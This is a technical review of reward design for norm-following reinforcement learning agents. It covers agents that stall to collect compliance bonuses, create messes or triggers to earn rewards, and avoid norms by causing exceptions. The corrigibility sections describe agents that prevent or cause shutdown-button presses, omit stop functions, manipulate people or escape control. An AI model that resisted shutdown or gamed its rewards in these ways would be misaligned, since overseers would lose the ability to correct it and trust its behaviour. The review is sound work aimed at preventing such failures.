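A bonus for every compliant step is the same as a constant wage of r per step, combined with a fine for violations. For a run of T steps, the wage adds up to

r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

If the automaton recovers after a violation, the agent loses r for each violating step. If it does not recover, the agent loses the compliance reward for every step from the first violation to the end of the run.

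The penalty for each violation enforces the rule. The constant reward for each step affects which policy is optimal only if the agent can influence when a run ends, and it then rewards the agent for prolonging the run.

In the merchant example, a single number, r, sets both the reward for complying and the penalty for violating. With an automaton that recovers, each point added to r makes taking the wood less attractive by 0.656 points and makes giving up more attractive by 1.428 points. Raising r therefore encourages stalling more than twice as strongly as it deters the violation.

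The decomposition also gives a general test for stalling. Suppose an agent in some state could finish its task in T more steps, for a task return of J, without violating the rule. Suppose it could also wait there at no cost for as long as it liked. Waiting forever earns r/(1 − γ), while finishing earns J + r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Waiting is better when

r > (1 − γ)J/γᵀ.

For the merchant, with J = 75.37 and T = 10, this gives the threshold of 21.6. The merchant cannot wait forever, but the threshold for putting off the journey is the same.

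For the robot, J is 10γᵀ⁻¹, so the threshold is 10(1 − γ)/γ at any distance from the office. This is why it is 1.11 both on a run without a call and on the longer run with one. On the run with a call, the robot is also delaying a duty already in force, which raises further questions about deadlines.

A penalty for each step of the task reduces the incentive to stall. If the agent receives a bonus r and a penalty c for each step it waits, it gains only r − c per step, so a bonus smaller than the penalty cannot make it stall. The merchant's failed attempts carry no penalty until the fifteenth.

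### Paying the remaining wage at the end

If the trouble comes from the wage stopping when the run ends, the designer can apply the terminal correction for constant rewards and pay out the remaining wage, r/(1 − γ), at that point. The total wage is then the same for every length T:

r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀ × r/(1 − γ) = r/(1 − γ).

In the merchant example at γ = 0.9, the final payment is 10r, whether the run ends at the market or with the merchant's defeat. With an automaton that recovers after a violation, the returns become:

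| Policy | Total return | At r = 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 75.37 + 10r | **1,175.4** |
| Violating | 143.04 + 9.344r | 1,170.9 |
| Stalling | −10.29 + 10r | 1,089.7 |
| Stalling for 14 attempts, then compliant | 17.24 + 10r | 1,117.2 |

The compliant policy now beats both forms of stalling at every bonus r, and it beats the violating policy once r exceeds 103.14. The repair removes the upper limit on r, so every bonus above 103.14 works, whereas none did before. With a smaller bonus, the merchant still takes the wood.

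If the automaton never recovers, the designer also has to decide whether an agent that has broken the rule should receive the final reward, which consists of the bonuses for the remaining steps. Without this reward, the robot helped and delivered promptly only when the per-step bonus r was between about 0.79 and 1.11. If every run that ends receives it, the robot does so for any r above 2.71, the same threshold as for a single penalty at the violation. If only compliant runs receive it, the threshold falls to 0.27, because a robot that ignores the call also loses the bonuses for all later steps.

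The repair requires the designer to know the agent's discount factor and to give the final reward however the run ends. At γ = 0.99, that reward is 100 times the per-step bonus, so a bonus of 145, just enough to deter the merchant from taking the wood, would require a final reward of 14,500. The merchant's task rewards are only 50 and 100, and an agent may struggle to learn from such small differences between large totals. With γ = 1, the final reward would be infinite, so the designer would instead have to subtract r for every step when the run ends.

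Since the corrected compliance reward doesn't affect the agent's choices, the designer could drop it and keep only the penalty for violations, which is essentially what Neufeld and colleagues did.

### Stalling in experiments and in a later method

Neufeld and colleagues developed their remedy after seeing the problem in their own experiments. They report that agents with a compliance bonus extended their runs to collect more of it and got stuck in cycles. They give no figures for how often this happened or how large the bonuses were, so their report confirms that learning agents can find the loophole but not how commonly they do.

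Robohub makes the stronger claim that in some scenarios an agent will either ignore the norms or procrastinate "no matter which rewards we choose". The merchant example supports this only for a fixed γ and a fixed bonus at every compliant step. Adding the final payment makes the compliant policy optimal in the same environment.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler reviewed earlier attempts to teach explicit norms to agents with neural networks. They judged that the method in Xiao, Li and Wang's *Model-free motion planning of complex tasks subject to ethical constraints* (2024) is prone to the same procrastination because it rewards compliance instead of punishing violations.

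That reason is not enough by itself. An agent has an incentive to stall only if it earns the reward while the rule does not apply and can also make its run longer. A closely related method shows how much depends on these conditions. *Model-free reinforcement learning for motion planning of autonomous agents with complex tasks* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also turned a temporal-logic formula into an automaton and rewarded the agent for reaching accepting states. In one task on a ten-by-ten grid, each such visit earned a reward of 10.

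If the formula were only "always (β implies α)", this scheme would reward the agent at every step without a violation, as the restraining bolt does. But the formulas in the grid tasks combine a prohibition with a goal. One requires the agent to keep returning to cells marked "a", or to cells marked "b", and never to enter a trap. An agent that avoids the traps but never visits either kind of cell does not satisfy this formula, so with a correct automaton it cannot collect the reward forever.

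For a second task, in which the agent had to visit "a" and then "b" repeatedly, Li and colleagues changed the reward so that the agent earned it only when the automaton moved to a different state. An agent would then earn nothing for staying in Kept, so vacuous compliance would go unrewarded even if the formula consisted only of a conditional norm. Their training episodes on the grid also had a fixed length of 600 steps, so the agent could not have earned more by prolonging the run.

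Neufeld and colleagues themselves describe Xiao, Li and Wang's method as using a single temporal-logic formula. If that formula includes the agent's goal, as in the grid tasks, vacuous compliance alone does not satisfy it. The judgement is correct for a version that rewards every step in an accepting state, applies to a conditional norm alone and lets the agent decide when to finish. For other versions, a designer would have to check the reward and episode length before concluding that the agent has a reason to stall.

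## Pay only for fulfilment: agents that create the triggering condition

A designer can remove the bonus for vacuous compliance by rewarding compliance only when the agent fulfils a duty already in force. An agent that stalls while no norm applies then earns no bonus. But the agent can earn the bonus only after a duty is triggered, so it may gain by triggering the duty itself. If the trigger would reduce its total reward, the agent has a reason to prevent it.

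### The range of safe bonuses

Suppose that causing the trigger costs the agent c, that fulfilling the duty k steps later costs it e, and that the designer pays r at fulfilment. If the trigger occurs on its own, the agent gains r − e by fulfilling the duty, so it complies when r is greater than e. If the agent causes the trigger, it loses c now and gains r − e after k steps. A manufactured trigger therefore pays when

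γᵏ(r − e) > c.

The agent complies honestly and leaves the trigger alone only if

e < r < e + c/γᵏ.

With c = 2, e = 3, k = 2 and γ = 0.9, the safe range runs from 3 to 5.47. At r = 5, manufacturing a trigger subtracts 2 from the agent's return and adds 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, a net loss. At r = 6 it adds 2.43, a net gain of 0.43 each time. The table gives the upper limit for other values of c and k, and the lower limit is always 3.

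| Cost of causing the trigger | Upper limit, k = 2 | Upper limit, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.47 | 8.74 |
| 1 | 4.23 | 5.87 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 4.43 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |

The range shrinks to nothing as c falls to zero. Only the agent's own losses count towards c, so c can be zero even when the trigger does great harm to other people.

The agent doesn't have to cause the trigger with certainty, either. An action that raises the trigger's probability by δ increases the agent's expected return when δγᵏ(r − e) > c. Neglect that loses the agent 0.2 in reward and raises the probability of an accident by 0.1 has the same limit, 5.47, as a deliberate act that loses it 2 and makes the accident certain.

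The robot on six cells has no safe range if it can cause a call without penalty or extra steps. Suppose it can knock over a person in T2 as it enters the cell, and then help. On a run without a genuine call, this route returns 6.561 + 0.81r, compared with 9 for driving straight to the office, so the robot does better by causing a call once r exceeds 3.01. It needs the same bonus to stop for a genuine call.

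The problem is worse if the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly. By staying in T2 and knocking the person over and helping them on alternate steps, it collects 0.81r/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.26r. At r = 2.5, this is about 10.66, more than it earns by delivering the parcel, even though a bonus of that size is too small to make it stop for a single genuine call.

### Robots that make their own work

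The best-known example of an agent creating the triggering condition comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. If a cleaning robot earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". Tipping over a bin takes very little effort, so c is small. With c = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the safe range is only 3 to 3.12.

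*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for collecting dirt. It punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt over and over. One puncture lets it recreate the triggering condition any number of times, so each repeat takes almost no effort.

Both robots are thought experiments. They show that the incentive exists, but not that a robot in training would find it.

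*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses capping the total reward. A cap limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to make messes. If the designer rewards the robot for cleaning up at most ten messes a day and people make three, the robot can still earn more reward by making seven more and cleaning them up.

### Paying for amends

The trigger of a contrary-to-duty obligation is a violation, so a bonus for fulfilling the obligation can reward the agent for breaking the first rule. Take the rule "If you have hurt her feelings, you should make amends", and suppose that hurting her gains the agent g and incurs a penalty p. The cost of the trigger is then p − g, and hurting her in order to make amends pays when

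γᵏ(r − e) > p − g.

With r = 5, e = 3 and k = 2, the penalty must exceed the gain by at least 1.62. The designer therefore can't choose the penalty for a violation independently of the bonus for repairing it. The same problem can arise when a developer rewards a language model for admitting its own faults.

Neufeld and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching a penalty to each rule. Their "pacifist" merchant loses 5 for entering a dangerous area, and 120 if bandits attack it there and it doesn't give up its goods by unloading them. They trained it for 5,000 episodes on a map where it had to cross one dangerous area. It unloaded when the bandits attacked, then avoided a second dangerous area even though the route through it had more resources.

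A trained agent behaved this way, though in a single small environment. If the designers had paid 120 for unloading instead, a merchant with nothing to lose would have gained 0.9 × 120 − 5 = 103 by walking into danger.

### Breaking one norm and collecting on the others

An agent with several norms may also break one and still earn the bonuses for the rest. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) raises this problem for a simulated robot that learns to shop. The robot's norms come from an "institution", a set of rules written for general roles, actions and objects, such as a buyer, paying and a cash register. A program checks whether the robot has fulfilled each norm, violated it or done neither, and rewards the robot accordingly.

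Tomic and colleagues warn that if each norm has its own fixed reward, the robot may break one temporal norm, collect the rewards for the others and get stuck in that behaviour. They give this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result.

In one experiment the robot had five norms. Three required it to take the right item, pay at the register and leave through the door, and the other two fixed the order of these acts. The robot earned 0.2 for each norm it fulfilled and another 1 for fulfilling all five. Fulfilling only four would have earned 0.8 instead of almost 2, so full obedience was still better. The danger was that the robot would settle on the worse behaviour during training.

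Without the extra 1, breaking a norm could be optimal. The experiments used γ = 0.99. If obeying one norm delayed all five rewards by 23 steps or more, the robot would do better to break it and collect the other four without that delay.

Tomic and colleagues tested two remedies, with ten training runs of each. One stopped all norm rewards after a violation. The other also restarted the episode and penalised the robot for the time remaining, so that it wouldn't benefit from using a violation to finish early. Restarting worked slightly better, although some runs of both versions had not reached a near-optimal policy after 4 million steps. They did no comparison run without a remedy, so the experiment doesn't show how often the robot would otherwise have learned to exploit the norm rewards.

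Neither remedy suits contrary-to-duty obligations. A robot that has left without paying earns nothing for going back to pay.

### The shutdown button

Some triggers stop the agent from earning its ordinary reward. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study the rule that an agent must shut down if its programmers press a button. They want an agent that shuts down after a press but neither prevents nor causes one.

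Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. It earns its task return V if they have not pressed it, and a reward h for shutting down if they have. The paper proves that the agent will give up some reward to make the press less likely if h is too low, or more likely if h is too high. An agent that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

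Suppose V is 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can give up x of its task return to make the press either impossible or certain.

- Leaving the button alone returns 5 + h/2.
- Preventing the press returns 10 − x, which is better if h is below 10 − 2x.
- Causing the press returns h, which is better if h is above 10. The cost x makes no difference here, because the agent never does the task.

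The safe range for h is 8 to 10 at x = 1, but only 9.8 to 10 at x = 0.1. Soares and colleagues likewise note that h has to be closer to the value of carrying on as manipulation gets easier.

*Corrigibility* is purely theoretical, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned a similar choice into a test environment. An agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50, losing 1 per step. It must cross a tile that, half the time, freezes it until the episode ends at step 100. It can disable the tile by detouring to a button. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nothing interrupts the agent, while the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38.

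An interrupted run earns −100, so the direct route returns −29 on average, 67 less than disabling the tile. A designer who wanted to remove this incentive by compensating the agent would have to add at least 134 to its reward for each interruption.

Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods, A2C and Rainbow, in this environment and three others where the reward leaves out part of what the designer wants. Across the four environments, the agents learned to earn the reward but did poorly on the intended behaviour.

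Leike and colleagues also describe a remedy that changes the interruption instead of the reward. If the interruption overrides the agent's actions without freezing it, the override does not bias what Q-learning learns, because Q-learning's updates use the value of the best next action, regardless of what the override makes the agent do. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the actions the agent actually takes, so the override can bias it.

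### Compensating the agent for shutdown

If no fixed reward stays safe for long, the designer can adjust the reward as the agent's prospects change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person who keeps a finger on a detonator while watching over an AI. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues examine a version that adds a compensating term f to the shutdown reward. Given the agent's first action, f equals the expected task return if nobody presses the button minus the expected shutdown reward if somebody does. With a task return of 10 and a shutdown reward of 3, f is 7, and the agent receives 10 either way. If the agent wins a lottery that raises its task return to 1,000, f rises to 997.

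The agent still shuts down after a press, because f doesn't depend on what it does at that point. It also will not give up anything, however small, just to change the probability of a press. But Soares and colleagues found two serious faults.

The agent has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and including a working stop function would reduce its task return by 0.01. Leaving the function out would reduce its shutdown reward by 1,000, but the term f makes up for that loss, so the agent leaves the function out to keep the extra 0.01 of task return.

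The agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose its task return is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected return is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task return without a press is 10. The agent receives 10 after heads and, through f, 10 after tails. The compensation that was meant to make the agent indifferent to the trigger therefore gives it a reason to cause the trigger.

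*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) identifies another gap. If the designer calculates compensation from the agent's prospects once it has reached the button, the agent may still avoid the button by taking another route. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that the term does not cancel the task reward's own incentive to disable the button, as when a factory makes more cars if the button doesn't work. The paper recommends building the button so that pressing or disabling it uses up resources the agent needs for its task, which in effect keeps c high.

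### Later replies

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare utility indifference with causal indifference, a 2016 proposal. A causally indifferent agent acts as if somebody outside its control sets the instruction. It maximises the task return it would get if told to continue plus the shutdown reward it would get if told to stop.

This repairs both faults above. Leaving out the stop function now saves 0.01 in one term and loses 1,000 in the other. The arm has no value, because fixing the instruction at "continue" doesn't change the chance that the coin lands tails. But the agent still has no incentive to keep people properly informed, and a person who doesn't know what the agent is doing may not press the button in time.

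Carey and Everitt therefore define a stricter standard, shutdown instructability. The agent must obey a request to shut down. It must ensure that the person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. Shutting it down must also never be harmful on average, so that it can't escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. They show that earlier methods meet this standard only under strong assumptions. Their own algorithm imposes the three requirements directly, but it depends on knowing what the person values, and they acknowledge that a designer who knew that would hardly need the shutdown button.

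*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead considers an agent that knows its estimate of what people want may be wrong. A person's decision to switch the agent off is then useful evidence about what they want, so the agent has a reason to allow it. Carey and Everitt note that such an agent may ignore instructions if the person sometimes makes mistakes or if the agent's initial beliefs are inaccurate.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) has the agent plan in a model of the world where the button does not affect its reward. This removes the direct incentive to prevent a press. An indirect incentive can remain, for instance if the agent earns task reward for stopping people who try to press the button.

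*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) instead defends agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escapes control and reaches the shutdown button, it presses the button and does no further harm. This design deliberately sets h above the safe range. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein considers this objection less serious than it looks.

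Whether the agent presses the button itself or manipulates someone into pressing it probably depends on which is easier. An agent that can press the button itself has no need to threaten anyone, but it will also do no work. The philosopher Thornley's shutdown problem requires the agent to pursue other goals competently, so the designer has to keep the button out of its reach. Manipulating people into pressing it then becomes worthwhile for the agent.

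### Disabling the trigger

An agent may also escape a duty by keeping the duty's trigger from registering. In another thought experiment, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a robot rewarded for not seeing any messes closes its eyes.

An agent can also avoid a rule by creating the conditions for an exception to it. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz gives the example of a tram that must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to pick up extra passengers, falls behind, and then speeds. It has broken no rule, because its own delay has suspended the speed limit. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and compares it with people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. If the designer also rewards the agent for using a permitted exception, the agent has a stronger incentive to create one.

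His remedy depends on who is responsible for the exception. An agent is responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. The speeding counts as acceptable in two situations:

- Something outside the agent's control caused the exception, and the agent can't reach its goal while obeying the norm.
- The agent caused the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal in full compliance with the norms, and it had no compliant way to reach that goal without causing the exception.

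As worded, his formal definition requires both conditions, but his examples make sense only if one is enough.

Alcaraz tested the idea on six small environments without chance events, involving trams, cars and electricity grids. All three of his methods rank the objectives strictly, with avoiding violations first.

| Method | Cases with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | 1 of 6 |
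| Avoid violations, then avoid using exceptions the agent caused, then maximise reward | 4 of 6 |
| As above, but before reward, reach as many goals as possible and then comply as fully as possible | 5 of 6 |
| As above, but allow exceptions caused while pursuing another legitimate goal | 6 of 6 |

The last step settles whether an agent that shares electricity with its neighbours may then buy from the national grid. Sharing leaves the agent with less than it needs, which suspends a ban on buying. Alcaraz thinks the agent should be free to buy, but suggests the previous method for anyone who disagrees.

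Norm avoidance has the most direct evidence from trained agents of any failure in this family. Alcaraz first noticed it while testing one of his earlier systems. He doesn't report how often it occurred, and he designed the six environments to illustrate the problem, so the scores are useful for comparing the methods but provide little evidence of how common the failure is.

### When prevention is desirable

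Sometimes a designer would be glad if the agent prevented the trigger. *Reward is not enough* (2022) discusses a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness and so learns to encourage young children to make less mess. The paper objects that the reward alone does not rule out disastrous ways of keeping a kitchen clean, so the designer has to add rules about what the robot must not do.

The conditional norm O(α|β) leaves open whether β is bad. A mess or an injury is bad in itself, and the norm exists to limit the damage, so genuinely preventing it is welcome. The same is true of a contrary-to-duty obligation, where avoiding the trigger means obeying the first rule. A shutdown command or a call for help, by contrast, gives people a way to direct the agent, which they lose if the agent interferes.

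The two kinds of trigger often occur together. In T2, the robot should try to prevent falls but not the calls that follow them. If the designer penalizes every call, the robot can avoid the penalty by mopping the floor or by jamming the signal. Penalizing every fall instead encourages only the mopping, but it requires a sensor that detects falls even when nobody calls.

### A neutral ledger

The designer can reward fulfilment immediately without giving the agent a reason to create the triggering condition. This is done with a potential over automaton states, where Φ = −c₀ while a duty is open and Φ = 0 otherwise. The agent receives a penalty when the duty begins and a reward that offsets it when the duty is fulfilled.

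Let c₀ = 10 and γ = 0.9. When the trigger occurs, the agent receives 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. Each further step with the duty open gives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Fulfilment gives 0 + 10 = 10. If the trigger occurs at step 0 and the agent fulfils the duty at step 3, the discounted total is

−9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 10 = 0.

The total is zero in every other case too:

| What happens after the trigger at step 0 | Entries | Discounted total |
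|---|---|---|
| The agent fulfils the duty at step 1 | −9, 10 | 0 |
| The agent fulfils the duty at step 3 | −9, 1, 1, 10 | 0 |
| The agent never fulfils the duty and the run never ends | −9, 1, 1, 1, … | 0 |
| The run ends at step 2 with the duty still open | −9, 1, 10 | 0 |

Without the entries of 1, the agent would have a reason to avoid triggers. A ledger that only subtracted 10 at the trigger and added 10 at fulfilment would leave the agent with a net loss of 2.71 in the second case above, where it fulfils the duty at step 3.

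With the ledger, a mess that the robot makes and cleans up earns it nothing, and it still bears the costs c and e. This holds however large c₀ is, so the designer can make the reward for fulfilment large enough to guide learning. But the ledger has to record every trigger. If the vacuum cleaner's sensor counts only the dirt that goes in, the ledger misses the dirt that falls out of the punctured bag.

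The last two rows of the table show that the ledger, like any potential, does not enforce the duty. Enforcement needs a separate penalty p. With e = 3, fulfilment at step 2 and a deadline at step 4, the agent complies if 0.81p is more than 3, so p must exceed about 3.70. No value of p makes it profitable for the agent to manufacture a trigger.

The penalty does leave the agent a motive to avoid the trigger. Complying lowers the agent's return by 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so it would give up any smaller amount to prevent the duty from arising. If the agent sometimes fails to comply despite trying, a large penalty strengthens this motive. With a 10% chance of failure and p = 100, the expected penalty alone is 6.56, discounted to the time of the trigger.

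When the agent can comply reliably, the designer can remove the motive by also giving a bonus of r = 3 at fulfilment, which offsets what the agent loses by performing the duty. The bonus no longer has to exceed e, because the penalty already gives the agent a reason to comply. If causing the trigger and preventing it each reduce the agent's reward by 2, any bonus between 0.53 and 5.47 is safe. As both reductions fall to zero, the safe range shrinks to the single value 3, just as the safe reward for shutting down shrinks to the value of carrying on.

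## Deadlines, delay and rules without an end

Once a duty is in force, an agent can avoid it by putting it off, without violating it. Delay reduces the value of the bonus for fulfilling the duty, but the agent may gain more in the meantime than it loses. A deadline limits the delay, though a penalty at a distant deadline has little present value.

### A duty with no deadline

Suppose a hotel guest has borrowed an umbrella and gets a deposit of r back on returning it. Each step with the umbrella is worth g to the guest, and the hotel sets no date for its return. If the guest returns it after n steps, the total is

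(1 − γⁿ) × g/(1 − γ) + γⁿr.

As with the merchant who put off the journey, each further step of waiting raises the total if waiting forever, worth g/(1 − γ), is better than acting now. The guest therefore never returns the umbrella when

g > (1 − γ)r.

The right side is what the guest loses by receiving the deposit one step later. With r = 20, this loss is 2 at γ = 0.9, 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999, so a more patient agent delays the duty for a smaller gain.

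A penalty for violation doesn't help, because an achievement norm without a deadline has no moment of violation. A larger bonus can help. If g is 1 and returning the umbrella takes the guest an effort of 3, the bonus must exceed 103 at γ = 0.99. But a bonus that large also gives the guest a reason to borrow umbrellas just to return them.

A late fee of c per step can be smaller. Without any bonus, the guest returns the umbrella at once if c is more than g + (1 − γ)e, where e is the effort. This threshold is 1.03 in the example. If the guest can leave the hotel, the designer also needs a final charge of more than 3 for leaving with the umbrella, since leaving would otherwise stop the fee.

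With a deadline, an agent that would otherwise delay forever complies at the last moment. With r = 20, g = 1 and no effort, the guest keeps the umbrella until the last permitted step. Now suppose each attempt to return it fails one time in ten, and the run ends at the deadline. The guest then first tries one step before the last, tries again if that fails, and misses the deadline one time in a hundred. The designer can reduce this risk by setting the deadline earlier than necessary or by adding a late fee.

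### A penalty that arrives late

The guest might also sell the umbrella. Suppose the sale earns g immediately, and the hotel charges a penalty p at checkout, D steps later. The penalty is worth γᴰp at the time of the sale, so it deters the guest only if

p > g/γᴰ.

With g = 10, D = 20 and γ = 0.9, the penalty must exceed about 82. The table gives the minimum penalty for other deadlines and discount factors, still with g = 10.

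| Steps to the deadline | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 1,940 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 27.3 | 11.1 |

A high γ therefore helps with deadline penalties, but makes delay more attractive when there is no deadline. Punctual and maintenance norms avoid the problem in the table because the violation happens at the moment of the lapse and can be penalized immediately.

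The designer could instead charge the guest at the sale, when returning the umbrella becomes impossible. Any penalty above 10 is then enough, whatever D and γ are. Charging early also removes a motive to postpone the deadline. With γ = 0.9, a guest who has sold the umbrella and faces a penalty of 83 at checkout would rather stay forever if each further step at the hotel costs less than 8.3.

Potential-based shaping can't achieve the same thing, because it can move the whole penalty to the moment of the sale only at its discounted value of about 0.12p, so p must still exceed 82. Charging the full amount early, unlike shaping, changes the underlying compliance reward.

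It is hard to know when a duty has become impossible to fulfil. The automaton for an achievement norm moves to Broken only at the deadline, but whether the guest can still comply before then depends on the environment, such as whether a nearby shop sells the same umbrella. If the designer penalizes the guest too early, a guest who could still replace the umbrella no longer has a reason to. Refunding the penalty restores that reason, but the refund must not be worth more than the original penalty, or the guest could gain by selling umbrellas and replacing them.

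### Why discounting fails for "eventually"

With a fixed deadline and a known γ, the designer can calculate a large enough penalty. A rule such as "eventually b" sets no limit on the delay, and the designer may not know how long the agent needs. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a rule can be translated into a reward that preserves optimality, meaning that every policy optimal for the reward is also optimal for the rule. A policy is optimal for the rule if it maximizes the probability that an endless run satisfies the rule. The designer knows the states, the actions and what is true in each state, but not the transition probabilities, so the reward has to work whatever those probabilities are.

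They proved that no such translation into discounted rewards exists for "eventually b". They gave a set of four states and two actions for which, whatever reward machine and discount factor the designer chooses, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the reward but not for the rule. The result applies when the designer must choose without knowing the probabilities. A designer who already knew them could choose a reward to suit them.

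In their example, the agent makes one choice. The quick option leads straight to b with some probability, say 0.9, and otherwise to a dead end. The slow option leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for b with probability q at each step. The slow option is better for the rule because it reaches b with probability 1, however small q is. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching b. The quick option then returns 0.9, and the slow option returns γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)):

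| Chance of leaving the waiting state | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.01 | 0.497 | **0.909** | **0.990** |
| q = 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.500 | **0.909** |
| q = 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.500 |

The agent chooses the slow option only in the three cases in bold. For any γ below 1, it chooses the quick one if q is small enough.

A cleverer reward doesn't help. Any suitable reward must rank reaching b at once above staying in the waiting state forever. Because of discounting, most of that difference comes from the first t steps, for some t. The adversary can then make q so small that the agent almost certainly spends those t steps waiting. The slow option then earns almost the same as waiting forever, so the quick option earns more even if it carries a small risk of a dead end. The argument also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, and Alur and colleagues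 note that it extends to rules of the form "always safe".

Several methods keep discounting and guarantee the right optimum if γ is close enough to 1. This threshold depends on the unknown probabilities. In the example, γ must exceed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1q), which is 0.9989 for q = 0.01 and 0.99989 for q = 0.001. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes one such method, where the designer chooses the discount factor using assumptions about the unknown environment. A designer with a reliable lower bound on q can use these methods safely.

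*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) describes the negative result more strongly than Alur and colleagues do, as ruling out any reduction from reaching a goal to discounted reward. Alur and colleagues also proved that no translation that modifies the environment can guarantee near-optimal policies for "always safe" if each step of the modified environment uses at most one step of the original. They left open whether a translation could succeed with no limit on the number of original steps.

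### Average reward and rare events

The other common way to combine rewards over an endless run is the limit average, which is the average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. A finite delay doesn't change this average. For "eventually b", the designer can use a reward machine that gives nothing until b occurs and 1 at every step from then on. A run averages 1 if it reaches b and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching b, which is 0.9 for the quick option and 1 for the slow one.

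For "always safe", the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. When this bonus for every compliant step competes with a task reward, it makes an agent stall. Here the bonus doesn't change which policy is optimal, because the rule is the only objective and an agent that stalls forever satisfies it.

The rule "infinitely often b" is harder because it requires b to recur forever but sets no limit on the gaps. The obvious reward is 1 whenever b is true. Suppose one option leads with probability 0.9 to a place where b is true at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The other always leads to a loop where b is true once every hundred steps. The reward favors the first option, which averages 0.9 per step compared with 0.01 for the second, but only the second is certain to satisfy the rule.

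The designer could give a reward of 1 at every step where b has occurred within the last ten steps. The loop then earns an average of 0.1 per step, which is still too little. Extending the window to a hundred steps would fix the problem in this environment, but not in one where b occurs once every ten thousand steps.

Alur and colleagues proved that this failure is general for abstract reward machines, which read only labels such as "b is true" and not the states and actions themselves. For every abstract machine with average reward, there is an environment where some policy is optimal for the reward but not for the rule. Their proof looks at cycles in the machine:

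1. A cycle that reads b at every step must average more than one that never reads b. Otherwise, the machine would fail in an environment where the agent simply chooses between the two.
2. The machine has finitely many cycles, so the gap between these averages is at least some positive ε.
3. An environment can drive the machine round a cycle without b many times, then produce b once, and repeat this forever. The rule holds, but with enough repetitions the average exceeds that of the cycle without b by at most ε/2.
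4. The other option leads to b at every step with a probability slightly below 1. It still has the higher expected average, although it sometimes fails the rule.

A machine with finite memory and no other information can't distinguish an event that is rare from one that has stopped happening.

### A reward machine built for the environment

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can. Their result covers every ω-regular rule, meaning any rule on endless traces that a finite automaton can check, including every rule in linear temporal logic.

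They first showed that the machine's memory is necessary. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. At its starting point it can either stay put or drive to the station and back. If the reward depends only on the current step, a car that visits once and then stays put forever has the same average reward as one that never leaves, because a single trip has no effect on the long-run average. So whenever visiting once is optimal, never visiting is optimal too, even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

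Their construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The designer looks for sets of product states where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the rule by visiting every state again and again. Rewarding the agent just for being in such a set isn't enough. If the rule is "visit the far room infinitely often", the set may contain both the near room and the far room, and an agent that stayed in the near room would earn the full reward. The designer therefore selects one action for each state so that these actions keep the agent moving through the whole set. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows them, and nothing after it first deviates.

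If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records those that have occurred and works out the sets from that record. An agent that deviates earns nothing until it discovers a new transition, which triggers a recalculation. With probability 1, a run that settles into a rewarded pattern eventually reveals every transition in that pattern. No policy's average reward therefore exceeds its probability of satisfying the rule. For every policy, there is also another whose average reward is at least the first policy's probability of satisfying the rule, so policies that maximize average reward also maximize the probability of satisfying the rule. By the same argument, a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best probability.

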